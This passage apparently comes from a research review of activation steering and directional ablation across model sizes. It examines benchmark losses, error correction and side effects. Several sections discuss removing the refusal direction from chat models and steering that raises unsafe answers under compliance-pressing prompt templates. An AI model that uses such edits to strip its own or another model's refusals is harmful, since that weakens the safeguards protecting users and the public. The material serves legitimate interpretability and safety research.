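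If models correct interference, they should suppress pushes along arbitrary directions more than pushes along real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction. They recorded how large the rotation had to be before a late layer changed by a set amount. They compared single concept directions, such as wealth and gender, with mixtures of the two, and modelled the response to a push $v$ as a function of

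$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p$$

where $f_i$ is a feature direction and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it. If $p = 2$, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions works as well as either one alone. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture needs a larger push.

Difference-in-means directions gave a $p$ of about 2.3 across six models, compared with about 2 for random directions and principal components. This supports error correction that favours features, but the preference is small. An equal mixture of two directions has a component of $1/\sqrt 2$ along each, so it needs to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a single direction to have the same effect. For $p = 2.3$, that is only 5% larger.

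It's unclear whether this makes larger models harder to steer. Error correction of this kind should weaken the noise in an estimated direction more than the feature itself, so it would weaken a well-estimated direction least. The six models have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not look for a trend with size.

### More layers after the intervention

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the added vector because more computation follows it. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and the 70B has 80, so adding the vector at 40% of the depth leaves about 19 layers after it in the 7B model and 48 in the 70B.

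A deeper model doesn't necessarily dilute an added direction more than a shallower one. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles to what is already in the residual stream. The stream's length then grows as the square root of the number of layers. From 40% of the depth to the end, it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1/0.4} \approx 1.6$ in a model of any depth, so a direction added at 40% shrinks by that factor relative to the stream.

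If later layers actively corrected for an added direction, less of it would remain in models with more layers after the injection. For example, if each later layer removed 3% of what remained, 56% would be left after 19 layers but only 23% after 48. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found signs of such correction. After an injection, the cosine similarity between the steered and normal residual streams rose back towards 1 over later layers, and the component along the injected direction decayed exponentially.

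The rise in cosine similarity would happen even if later layers did not correct the push. Adding a push of length 33 at right angles to a residual stream of length 100 gives a cosine of 0.95 between the streams with and without the push. If later layers increase the stream's length to 400 and leave the push unchanged, the cosine rises to 0.997. The decay of the injected component is better evidence of correction, because the component can shrink only if later layers write in the opposite direction. Whether each layer corrects at a similar rate in small and large models remains untested.

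Redundancy could have a similar effect. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that models behave partly like collections of shallow networks working in parallel, so they don't rely heavily on any single path. A larger model has more layers and attention heads that could supply the original information by another route. A direction added at one layer would then act against more components that still push the output toward the normal answer.

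### Recovery during an answer

A model can also recover from steering partway through a response. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. With the steering still active, it then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation.

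McKenzie and colleagues made the models comparable by adjusting the strength of each direction until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. The 70B model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, while the other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. The count included only explicit restarts, so it would miss a model that drifted back to the topic without saying so. They also could not separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

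Much of this recovery seems to come from the model reading the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the 70B model an off-topic opening without steering it, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of trials. But reading on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a restart. Under the same steering, the model's own corrections improved its answers 2.1 times as much as experimenter-supplied on-topic text of the same length.

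Models recover from steering in only a few percent of answers, which is too rare to explain a threefold or tenfold difference in steering strength. Recovery could not affect measurements on a single next token, such as Billa's. It matters more in long answers, where an experimenter who scores only the final text could count a model that was steered and then corrected itself as a failure to steer.

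## What removing a direction costs in ability, by model size

Directional ablation has no strength setting, so its effects are easier to compare across model sizes than those of steering. The expected loss to unrelated features, calculated algebraically, is too small for any benchmark to detect, so a visible loss of ability must have some other cause.

### Thirteen chat models before and after ablation

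Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the widest early set of measurements in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They removed the refusal direction from 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and gave each the same tests before and after.

The table shows the changes in percentage points. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K has school maths problems. The four-test average also includes ARC (school science) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The last column shows how much prediction error rose on answers that the unmodified model had written.

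| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of four tests | TruthfulQA | Error on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −4.6 | +0.009 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | −6.3 | −2.1 | −3.7 | +0.036 |
| Qwen 14B | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −2.5 | +0.006 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −1.4 | +0.015 |
| Yi 6B | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −5.9 | +0.034 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −3.5 | +0.068 |
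| Gemma 2B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −5.4 | +0.057 |
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −2.4 | +0.027 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.008 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.4 | +0.014 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.003 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.5 | −3.4 | +0.018 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −2.3 | +0.010 |

Arditi and colleagues report that, except on TruthfulQA, scores stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score for every model but Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Neither exception fits a simple size trend. Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K while the much smaller Qwen 1.8B lost 0.3, and Yi 34B is the larger of the two Yi models.

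The four-test average gives the hypothesis some support. In all five families, the largest model lost less than the smallest, which would happen by chance one time in 32. But the gaps are only 0.1 to 0.9 points, and adding a sixth test, a shortened version of HellaSwag, reverses the order in the Yi family.

The pattern is much clearer on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell in every model, and within every family each larger model lost less than the one below it. The average drop was 4.6 points in the smallest models and 2.1 in the largest. If size made no difference, this order would appear in all five families about once in 1,150 tries. The chance of seeing it on at least one of the six tests is closer to one in 200, so luck is still an unlikely explanation.

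The drop on TruthfulQA may be partly an intended effect of removing refusal rather than collateral loss. Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what chat models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model speculated about the government's motives. Larger models might lose less because they rely less on refusal to avoid repeating misconceptions.

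Either way, a drop of several points is far too large to come from random overlap. Wollschläger and colleagues found that better-chosen directions cut the TruthfulQA drop by about 40%, which also suggests that part of it comes from the choice of direction.

Removing the direction raised the error on the original model's own answers in all 13 models, with no consistent trend by size. The error rose more in the largest model than in the smallest for Qwen and Yi, and less for the other three families. Almost any edit will raise this error because it makes the original model's wording less likely, so a rise doesn't mean the new answers are worse.

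### How small a change a benchmark can detect

A score of $p$ on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 99% interval of about 3.5 points either way. A model could therefore lose three points and still count as unchanged.

Removing the direction lowered Yi 34B's MMLU score by 1.4 points, more than three times the standard error of about 0.4 for that benchmark of roughly 14,000 questions. The model's WinoGrande score fell by 1.3 points, but that benchmark has only 1,267 questions, so the drop is about one standard error.

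Comparing two model sizes is even harder, because each size's change in ability is itself a difference between two scores. If all four scores had independent standard errors of 1.4 points, the difference between the two changes would have a standard error of about 2.8 points.

The errors aren't independent, though, because each model answers the same questions before and after the edit. If $b$ answers change from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If a tenth of the GSM8K answers change, the standard error is 0.9 points for one model's change in accuracy and 1.2 points for the difference between two models' changes. The changes at two sizes would have to differ by about 2.5 points for us to be fairly confident that the difference is real. In the table above, the GSM8K changes in the smallest and largest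 models of a family never differ by more than 2.1 points.

Adding questions would improve precision, but slowly. If 5% of answers change in each model, detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two sizes would take about 400,000 questions.

Net scores also don't show how many answers changed. *CorrSteer* (2025) counted the changes for Gemma-2 2B on MMLU. Its steering method corrected 697 wrong answers and spoiled 182 right ones, a net gain of 515. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and spoiled 1,108, a net gain of 508. The net gains are nearly equal, but fine-tuning spoiled about six times as many right answers. Likewise, an ablation that leaves accuracy unchanged could be spoiling hundreds of right answers while correcting as many wrong ones.

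### Harder tests on reasoning models

Older benchmarks may also understate how much ability an edited model loses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) removed refusal directions from four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters that write out long reasoning before answering. It tested the models on AIME 2025 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and BBEH Mini (varied reasoning puzzles).

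Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. Most of the chat models lost far less on the older tests, though Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, a relative drop of 13%.

Individual drops are uncertain because the benchmarks are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so at 50% accuracy, a single run has a standard error of nine points. A 10% relative loss would be five points, or about half a standard error. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the same loss would be about 1.4 standard errors. But if the edits had no effect, ten or more drops in twelve would occur only about 2% of the time, so some of the loss is probably real.

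The loss may show up here because the answers are long. Suppose an edit adds a 1 in 100,000 chance, at each token, of an error that ruins the answer. It would then ruin 0.1% of 100-token answers, too few to detect on any benchmark, but 9.5% of 10,000-token answers. If this explanation is right, the older tests miss the loss because they need only short answers, such as a single letter on MMLU.

The two studies differ in more than the difficulty and length of their tests. The models had different training, and the reasoning study took the direction for its benchmark runs from activations on the reasoning text, so the direction could easily include something the model needs for reasoning. The earlier study also selected directions partly for how little they changed other behaviour. Running AIME on the 13 chat models, or MMLU on the four reasoning models, would show how much of the difference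 comes from the test.

The choice of direction can matter a lot, even for the same behaviour in the same model. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted how often the models failed to finish reasoning within a token limit on a separate set of prompts. Removing the direction taken from the reasoning text raised the share of unfinished chains in the 20B model, GPT-OSS, from 2.4% to 4.1%. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt raised it to 39.9%, roughly ten times as high, and some chains fell into loops or gibberish.

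Four models with different training can't show whether the loss of ability depends on model size. The results do weaken the claim that one direction can be removed with little loss of ability, because most of the evidence for that claim comes from tests with short answers.

### The same concept removed across a family

Refusal is hard to compare across models because their safety training differs so much. A better test would be to remove an ordinary feature, such as formality, from several sizes of one model family, adjusting each edit until the target behaviour fell by the same amount in every model. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

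*LEACE* comes closest to a matched comparison across model sizes. It erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of seven models. The method aims to remove all the linear information about part of speech, whatever the model's size, so the models are matched on what is removed from the representation rather than on how their behaviour changes. As a control, the experiment also erased random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte of text.

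| Model | No edit | Random subspace erased | Part of speech erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |

As the hypothesis predicts, the loss in ability from removing random subspaces in Pythia falls from 0.09 to 0.01 as the width grows from 768 to 5,120. If the subspaces had 17 dimensions, as in the BERT experiment, they took up 2.2% of the smallest model's residual stream and 0.3% of the largest's. But most of the drop comes between 160M and 1.4B parameters, after which hardly any loss remains. In LLaMA, the same control causes no measurable loss even at 7B.

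Erasing part of speech, by contrast, increases error more as LLaMA models get larger, from 1.04 to 1.34, and more in the two bigger Pythia models than in the two smaller ones. After the edit, the 6.9B and 12B Pythia models predict text worse than a table of token frequencies, which scores 2.66 bits.

Larger models may rely more on part of speech, or the damage may build up over more layers, since LLaMA 30B has 60 layers and the 7B has 32. Either would be the kind of dependence described in the star-rating example, and extra width does not prevent that. But part of speech is an extreme case, because predicting text without it is bound to be hard. Removing a narrower concept might give a different result.

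Two other studies compare model sizes while adding directions for ordinary concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added directions for moral concepts, such as care and fairness, scaled to the length of the residual stream, and measured the change in accuracy on 2,000 MMLU questions. The table shows the results of adding and subtracting these directions at the greatest strength tested, 40% of the stream's length.

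| Model | Away from the concept | Towards the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −2.85 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −5.20 | −1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | −1.25 | −0.80 |

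In Llama and the base versions of Qwen2.5, the larger model lost less ability. The instruction-tuned Qwen models barely changed at any size, so for the 7B model, instruction tuning mattered more than size. But the difference between the tuned and base models may simply reflect the layer used, because the experiment picked the layer where each model responded best, which was layer 3 in the tuned 7B model and layer 18 in the base one. Yu and colleagues also found that tuned Qwen models responded two to four times less strongly to the same relative push, so the intended effects don't match either. The push changed only the last token of the prompt, which probably makes the loss of ability look smaller than it would be in a long answer.

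In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to matching the on-target effect across model sizes. They tested 23 ways of making Gemma 2 models express a concept, and measured the side effect as the average loss on eleven measures of ability, fluency and safety. One learned method, which edits every layer, raised concept expression on a scale from 0 to 2 by 1.20 in the 2B model, with a side effect of 0.11, and by 1.30 in the 9B model, with a side effect of 0.12. The ratio of gain to side effect was about the same in both models, so this method was no more selective in the larger one.

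A poor edit can also greatly reduce a large model's ability. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while another kept the score within about 3 points of the original. The first method steered only activations that it classed as insufficiently honest, but it wrongly included those from ordinary neutral text.

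### Removing sycophancy

A developer would more likely want to correct sycophancy than refusal. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël edits weights instead of activations. He looks for the layer whose weight matrix has an unusually dominant direction, then shrinks that direction. The method needs no example texts.

The companion paper, Noël's *Belief Without Justification*, reports that editing a single matrix lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The exception was Mistral-7B, where the behaviour was spread across many directions. According to Noël, it was the only model in the set whose attention is limited to a window of preceding tokens in every layer, so the exception appears to depend more on architecture than on size.

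Strong doses reduced ability, and the loss grew nonlinearly with the dose. Noël gives a limit on the safe dose, which is lower when the dominant direction stands out more from the rest of the matrix. This makes sense, because a direction that dominates a layer's weights probably does more than produce flattery. At a suitable dose, the small model Gemma-4-E2B became less sycophantic and better at reasoning. A 2B-class model can therefore sometimes be edited this way without visible loss, and the dose may matter more than the size. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) likewise found that MMLU accuracy inevitably fell as the strength of an added direction increased.

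The most obvious side effect of making a model less sycophantic is that it may stop agreeing with people who are right, which a reasoning test would not detect. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested for this in Llama 3 8B. For each of 25 topics, a user put forward one view and, in a separate conversation, the opposite view. This distinguishes sycophancy, such as agreeing both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, from correct agreement, such as agreeing only that the Earth is round.

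Buchan subtracted the mean activation before the model agreed from the mean activation before it disagreed, and added the resulting vector at layer 8. On sycophantic topics, agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%. On topics with a clear scientific answer, agreement with the correct statement fell by 20%, or by 14% among statements with a similar starting rate. These included statements that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism.

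A test of false statements alone would have found no damage, since the model almost never agreed with those to begin with.

The direction therefore mixes sycophancy with agreement in general. The effect was still selective, mostly because of the direction itself. In a check on some of the items, this direction produced a gap of 75 percentage points between the two kinds of topic, compared with 7 for a random direction.

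The loss of ability also depended on the prompt. The main prompt asked the model to talk like a friend. When Buchan used a neutral prompt, the model was hardly sycophantic, agreeing on the same topics only 5% of the time. Yet at half the earlier strength, the vector cut agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the friendly prompt. In ordinary use, such a correction could do the most harm when the model is least sycophantic.

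The choice of layer 8, a quarter of the way through this model, may be part of the problem. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for agreeing with a user who is right and with one who is wrong nearly coincide in early layers and separate later. Buchan did find that activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along mostly different directions at layer 8. But one group of prompts was about pets and hot drinks and the other was about scientific facts, so the difference could come from the topic.

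Steering at layer 24 had almost no effect, so few layers are late enough for the concepts to have separated but early enough for an edit to work. The steering worked well in only one of the models tested. In Mistral-7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

### Why accuracy is an incomplete measure of helpfulness

In many multiple-choice tests, the model doesn't write anything. Yu and colleagues, for example, graded MMLU by comparing the model's scores for the letters A to D at a single position. An edited model could ramble, ignore half of a request or contradict a user who is right, and still pick the correct letter. Accuracy also changes only when the model's top choice changes, so it stays the same if the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 60%.

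In the MMLU test of moral directions, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 26% before any steering, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The model could almost certainly do better, so the scoring method probably didn't suit it. Its score was already so close to chance that the small changes under steering don't show whether it lost ability.

A model's behaviour can also change while its benchmark scores stay stable. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 5%, but made the models easier to talk into unsafe answers.

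Measures of open-ended writing detect some effects that these tests miss. Yang and colleagues had a language model grade answers from 0 to 2 for relevance to the request and for fluency. Adding a difference-in-means direction to Gemma 2 2B raised concept expression by 0.31 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. On prompts in four other languages, concept expression rose by the same amount, but relevance fell by 0.61 and fluency by 0.58. Describing the concept in the prompt instead raised concept expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, with almost no loss of fluency.

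A blind comparison of answers from the edited and original models would measure more directly how removing a direction affects helpfulness. AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday requests, can be used this way, as in the honesty study on Llama 3.3 70B. A win rate below 50% for the edited model means that the edit made answers worse. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so the comparison is no more precise than GSM8K, but it covers relevance, completeness and tone as well as correctness.

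The win-rate comparison also needs a control, because removing even a random direction changes the wording of most answers, and a judge may prefer one style. Comparing the original model with a copy that has a random direction removed would show how much the win rate shifts because of wording rather than ability.

To compare sizes, an experimenter could remove only a fraction $c$ of the component along the direction:

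$$h' = h - c\,(h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

To compare the models at the same on-target effect, one could raise $c$ in each until its flattery rate halved, for example, and then use the win rates to see whether the larger model lost less ability. The requests should include some where the model should agree with the user because the user is right, and some that take several thousand tokens to complete. Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format, would add a measure that doesn't depend on a judge. Yang and colleagues include a test of this kind, IFEval, and report its results separately.

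## Side effects of steering on other behaviour, by model size

Steering can make a model ruder, more talkative or less cautious without lowering its exam scores. If larger models have more separable feature directions, steering one trait should change other behaviour less in those models. Kozlowski and Boutyline found less spillover between related concepts in a 70B model than in a 3B one, but steering also had less effect on the intended concept in the 70B model. Studies of broader behaviour mostly find no clear improvement with size, and in one of them some side effects get worse.

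### Unsafe answers after steering unrelated traits

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers six chat models: four sizes of Qwen2.5 (3B to 32B), Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The researchers steered the models on nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a preference for short-term reward, none of which is explicitly linked to refusing harmful requests. They computed each trait's difference-in-means vector from activations at the answer letters of multiple-choice questions.

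They then added between −1.5 and 1.5 times the vector while the model answered 100 harmful requests. Some runs used the plain requests, and others used one of two standard prompt templates (A and B below) that press a model to comply. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were unsafe.

With plain requests, steering typically changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, steering towards some traits raised the share by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made unsafe answers more common, as one might expect of a more compliant model, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them less common.

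The overlap between a trait's vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. The researchers found the refusal direction, $\hat r$, by the method of Arditi and colleagues, as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. If $U(m)$ is the percentage of unsafe answers when the model is steered with $m$ times the vector $v$, they fitted

$$\frac{U(1.5) - U(-1.5)}{3} \approx \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat r)$$

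to the nine traits in each model. The left side is the average change per unit of strength. The table gives the slope, $\gamma_1$.

| Model | Plain requests | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −22 | +1 | −32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −27 | −125 | −66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −20 | −181 | −154 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −29 | −193 | −242 |
| Llama 2 7B | −18 | −37 | −54 |
| Gemma 7B | −52 | −82 | −39 |

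A slope of −193 means that a vector with an overlap of −0.1 raises the rate of unsafe answers by about 19 points per unit of strength. With template A, overlap explained at least 85% of the variance between traits in every model except the 3B, where it explained almost none.

Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A vector that pointed away from refusal made these refusals rarer, and one that pointed towards it made them much more common.

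### Smaller overlap, greater sensitivity

The steepening slopes cut against the hypothesis because overlap is only one of the things that determine a side effect. If unsafe answers change by $s$ points for each unit of push along the refusal direction, then

$$\text{change} \approx s \cdot m\,\|v\| \cdot \cos(v, \hat r)$$

A larger model may have a smaller overlap, $\cos(v, \hat r)$, and still show a larger side effect if its sensitivity, $s$, has grown enough to outweigh the smaller overlap.

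The Qwen results fit this description. Between the 7B and 32B models, the average change in unsafe answers fell slightly with template A, from 13.5 to 12.7 points, and more than doubled with template B, from 8.2 to 17.9. The slope became 1.5 times as steep with template A and 3.6 times as steep with template B. If the changes were exactly proportional to overlap, dividing a model's average change by its slope would give a number proportional to its typical overlap. By this rough estimate, typical overlap fell by about 40% with either template, and the steeper slope offset most of that fall with template A and more than offset it with template B.

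Width can't explain most of this. The 32B model is wider than the 7B (5,120 compared with 3,584), but that would make random overlaps only 16% smaller. The 14B model is as wide as the 32B, yet its slope with template B was much shallower (−154 compared with −242).

### Whether sensitivity really grows with size

The result depends on the kind of request the researchers used. With plain requests, the slope was about as steep in the 3B model as in the 32B. This could be partly a floor effect, since a model that gives very few unsafe answers without steering has almost no room to give fewer, and any decrease would be hard to detect.

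The 3B model's side effects showed no relation to overlap when template A was used, which may be a ceiling effect. The smaller Qwen models gave more unsafe answers before steering, and a steering vector can change little in a model that already complies with most requests. With template A, the average change in the 3B model was only 1.4 points. Its side effects did correlate with overlap for plain requests (−0.82) and template B (−0.94). The missing relation with template A is therefore poor evidence that small models keep refusal separate from other traits.

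Template B gives better evidence of a trend than template A. Its slope steepens with each increase in model size from 3B to 32B, each time by more than three standard errors in an ordinary regression calculation. With template A, the 95% intervals for the 7B model (−173 to −77) and the 32B model (−256 to −131) overlap heavily. Both calculations treat the nine traits as independent, which overstates their precision, because the researchers tested the traits on the same 100 requests with one run each.

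The strengths were also multiples of the raw vectors, not scaled to the residual stream. In the formula above, the slope per unit of cosine is $s\|v\|$, so vectors twice as long would double the slope even if the model were no more sensitive. Longer vectors should also have steepened the slopes for plain requests, but those stayed flat. Because of the floor, this doesn't fully rule out length as the explanation.

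More seriously, the comparison doesn't match the models on the intended effect. If the 32B model's sycophancy also responded 3.6 times as strongly as the 7B's, a developer could steer the larger model more weakly and get the same benefit with the same side effect.

Each model also had its own training run, which could have a large effect on its slope. With template A, the slopes of the three 7B models range from −37 to −125, a 3.4-fold difference at one size, compared with a 1.5-fold difference between the 7B and 32B Qwen models.

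### Projecting out the overlap

If a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction causes the side effect, removing the overlap should reduce it. The researchers applied the formula for directional ablation to each steering vector before adding it. This made the vector perpendicular to the refusal direction and did not change the model's own refusal signal. The table shows the average change in unsafe answers, in percentage points, with the original vectors and with the ablated ones.

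| Model | Plain requests | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.3 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 5.6 → 4.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 |

Projection reduced the side effect in every case, which is evidence that the overlap contributes to it, but about 80% of the effect usually remained. The average reduction was 20% at 7B and 14B and 19% at 32B, so projection worked no better in the larger models.

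Overlap can predict the side effect well yet account for only a fifth of it if several directions influence refusal. Suppose that five perpendicular directions influence refusal equally, and that each trait vector overlaps equally with all five. The overlap with any one of them then predicts the total effect perfectly, but removing that one leaves 80% of the effect. This is plausible, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal in a single model. Later layers could also turn a perpendicular push back into a refusal signal, as in the star-rating example.

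Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, cite a similar result for personality traits. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found that steering vectors still interfered with each other after being made perpendicular. This is a problem for the hypothesis at any model size, because if making two directions exactly perpendicular leaves most of a side effect in place, the slightly smaller overlaps in wider models are unlikely to remove it.

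### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Unsafe answers are one kind of side effect. Ong and colleagues looked for side effects among 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to using humour, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Compute a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts.
2. Add it at five strengths, up to the strongest push that leaves the text coherent, and generate answers to 96 prompts. The prompts include coding tasks, upset customers and borderline requests, so that each behaviour has a chance to appear.
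3. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. Fit a line to each behaviour's score as the strength increases.

About 50 directions in each model reliably changed their own behaviour. The table counts only the side effects of those.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
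| Median size of these, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of these above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |
| Effective number of patterns | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Within the Gemma family, the 12B model had more side effects than the 4B, and more of them were large. The measurement was about equally precise in both models, so the difference is probably real. However, the 12B model was steered more strongly because it stayed coherent at higher strengths. Its most common maximum was 4% of the residual stream's length, compared with 2% for the 4B. Relative to steering strength, the larger model's side effects may have been no greater than the smaller one's. Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model for this reason.

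A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in side effects in every model. In this pattern, directions that made answers more elaborate raised initiative, examples and explanation together, and lowered brevity. The last row of the table gives the effective number of independent patterns, measured by the participation ratio. Shuffled data gave 23 to 26. The ratio hardly differs between the two Gemma models, though it should rise with model size if behaviours become more independent.

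The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was affected than on which was steered. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in side-effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. So a behaviour's sensitivity matters here too. Initiative, for example, shifts easily when many different behaviours are steered, regardless of how much it overlaps with each of them.

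In a small control, steering with a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points, which is consistent with the algebra of unrelated features. Nearly all of the measured side effects must therefore come from something specific to the concept directions.

All of these results depend on an AI judge's scores. A second judge ranked the answers it rescored in a very similar order (correlation 0.93), but a human rater's scores met the agreement threshold on only four of fifteen behaviours. The ranking of effects by size is more reliable than their exact sizes.

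### Other comparisons within a family

Two other suites test several sizes of one model family. In Yang and colleagues' suite, a learned method was about equally selective in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. No activation-steering method made either model express a concept more strongly than a written prompt did without also causing more side effects. This held for over 99% of random weightings of the eleven side-effect measures, as long as the weights weren't concentrated on a few of them.

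Yang and colleagues' results for single-layer methods are harder to compare across sizes because they steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B. A difference between the models could come from the relative depth of steering alone.

Floor effects can also make edits to small models look cleaner than they are. Yang and colleagues found that methods that did more harm on one measure tended to do more harm on others, especially in the 9B model. They suggest that the 2B model fails many of the harder questions anyway, which hides damage. If an edit destroys a third of a model's above-chance ability on a four-option test, a small model that starts at 35% loses about 3 points, while a large one that starts at 70% loses 15.

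*SteeringSafety* has a bias in the opposite direction. It divides the improvement in the target behaviour by the room left for improvement, but reports side effects as raw changes. Raising a score from 50% to 55% gives an effectiveness of 0.1, and raising it from 90% to 95% gives 0.5. If the side effects were identical, the model that started at 90% would appear five times as selective. Larger models often start with higher scores, so this bias tends to favour them.

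The benchmark steers refusal, hallucination and bias with five methods and measures the effects on 18 datasets. In its main comparison of three models from different families, social behaviours (such as sycophancy) and moral and political judgements changed by more than 10 percentage points on average in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points in every model. Side effects were largest in the largest model but about equal in the 2B and 7B models, so family seems to matter more than size.

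Steering for the same goal can have opposite side effects in different models. When steered to hallucinate less, Gemma 2 2B agreed more with left-leaning opinions, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed more with right-leaning ones.

At all three Qwen2.5 sizes tested, from 1.5B to 7B, removing refusal disturbed social behaviours most, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. How much behaviours changed varied with each model's starting scores. Experiments on a small model may therefore help identify which behaviours to check in a larger one from the same family, but they are less useful for estimating how much those behaviours will change.

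For a given model size, side effects depended heavily on the choice of edit. By default, the benchmark rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on harmless requests too much. Removing this filter often more than doubled the side effects of steering refusal and hallucination. For refusal, applying the unfiltered edit only to prompts that resembled the target reduced the side effects to nearly the filtered level without making steering less effective.

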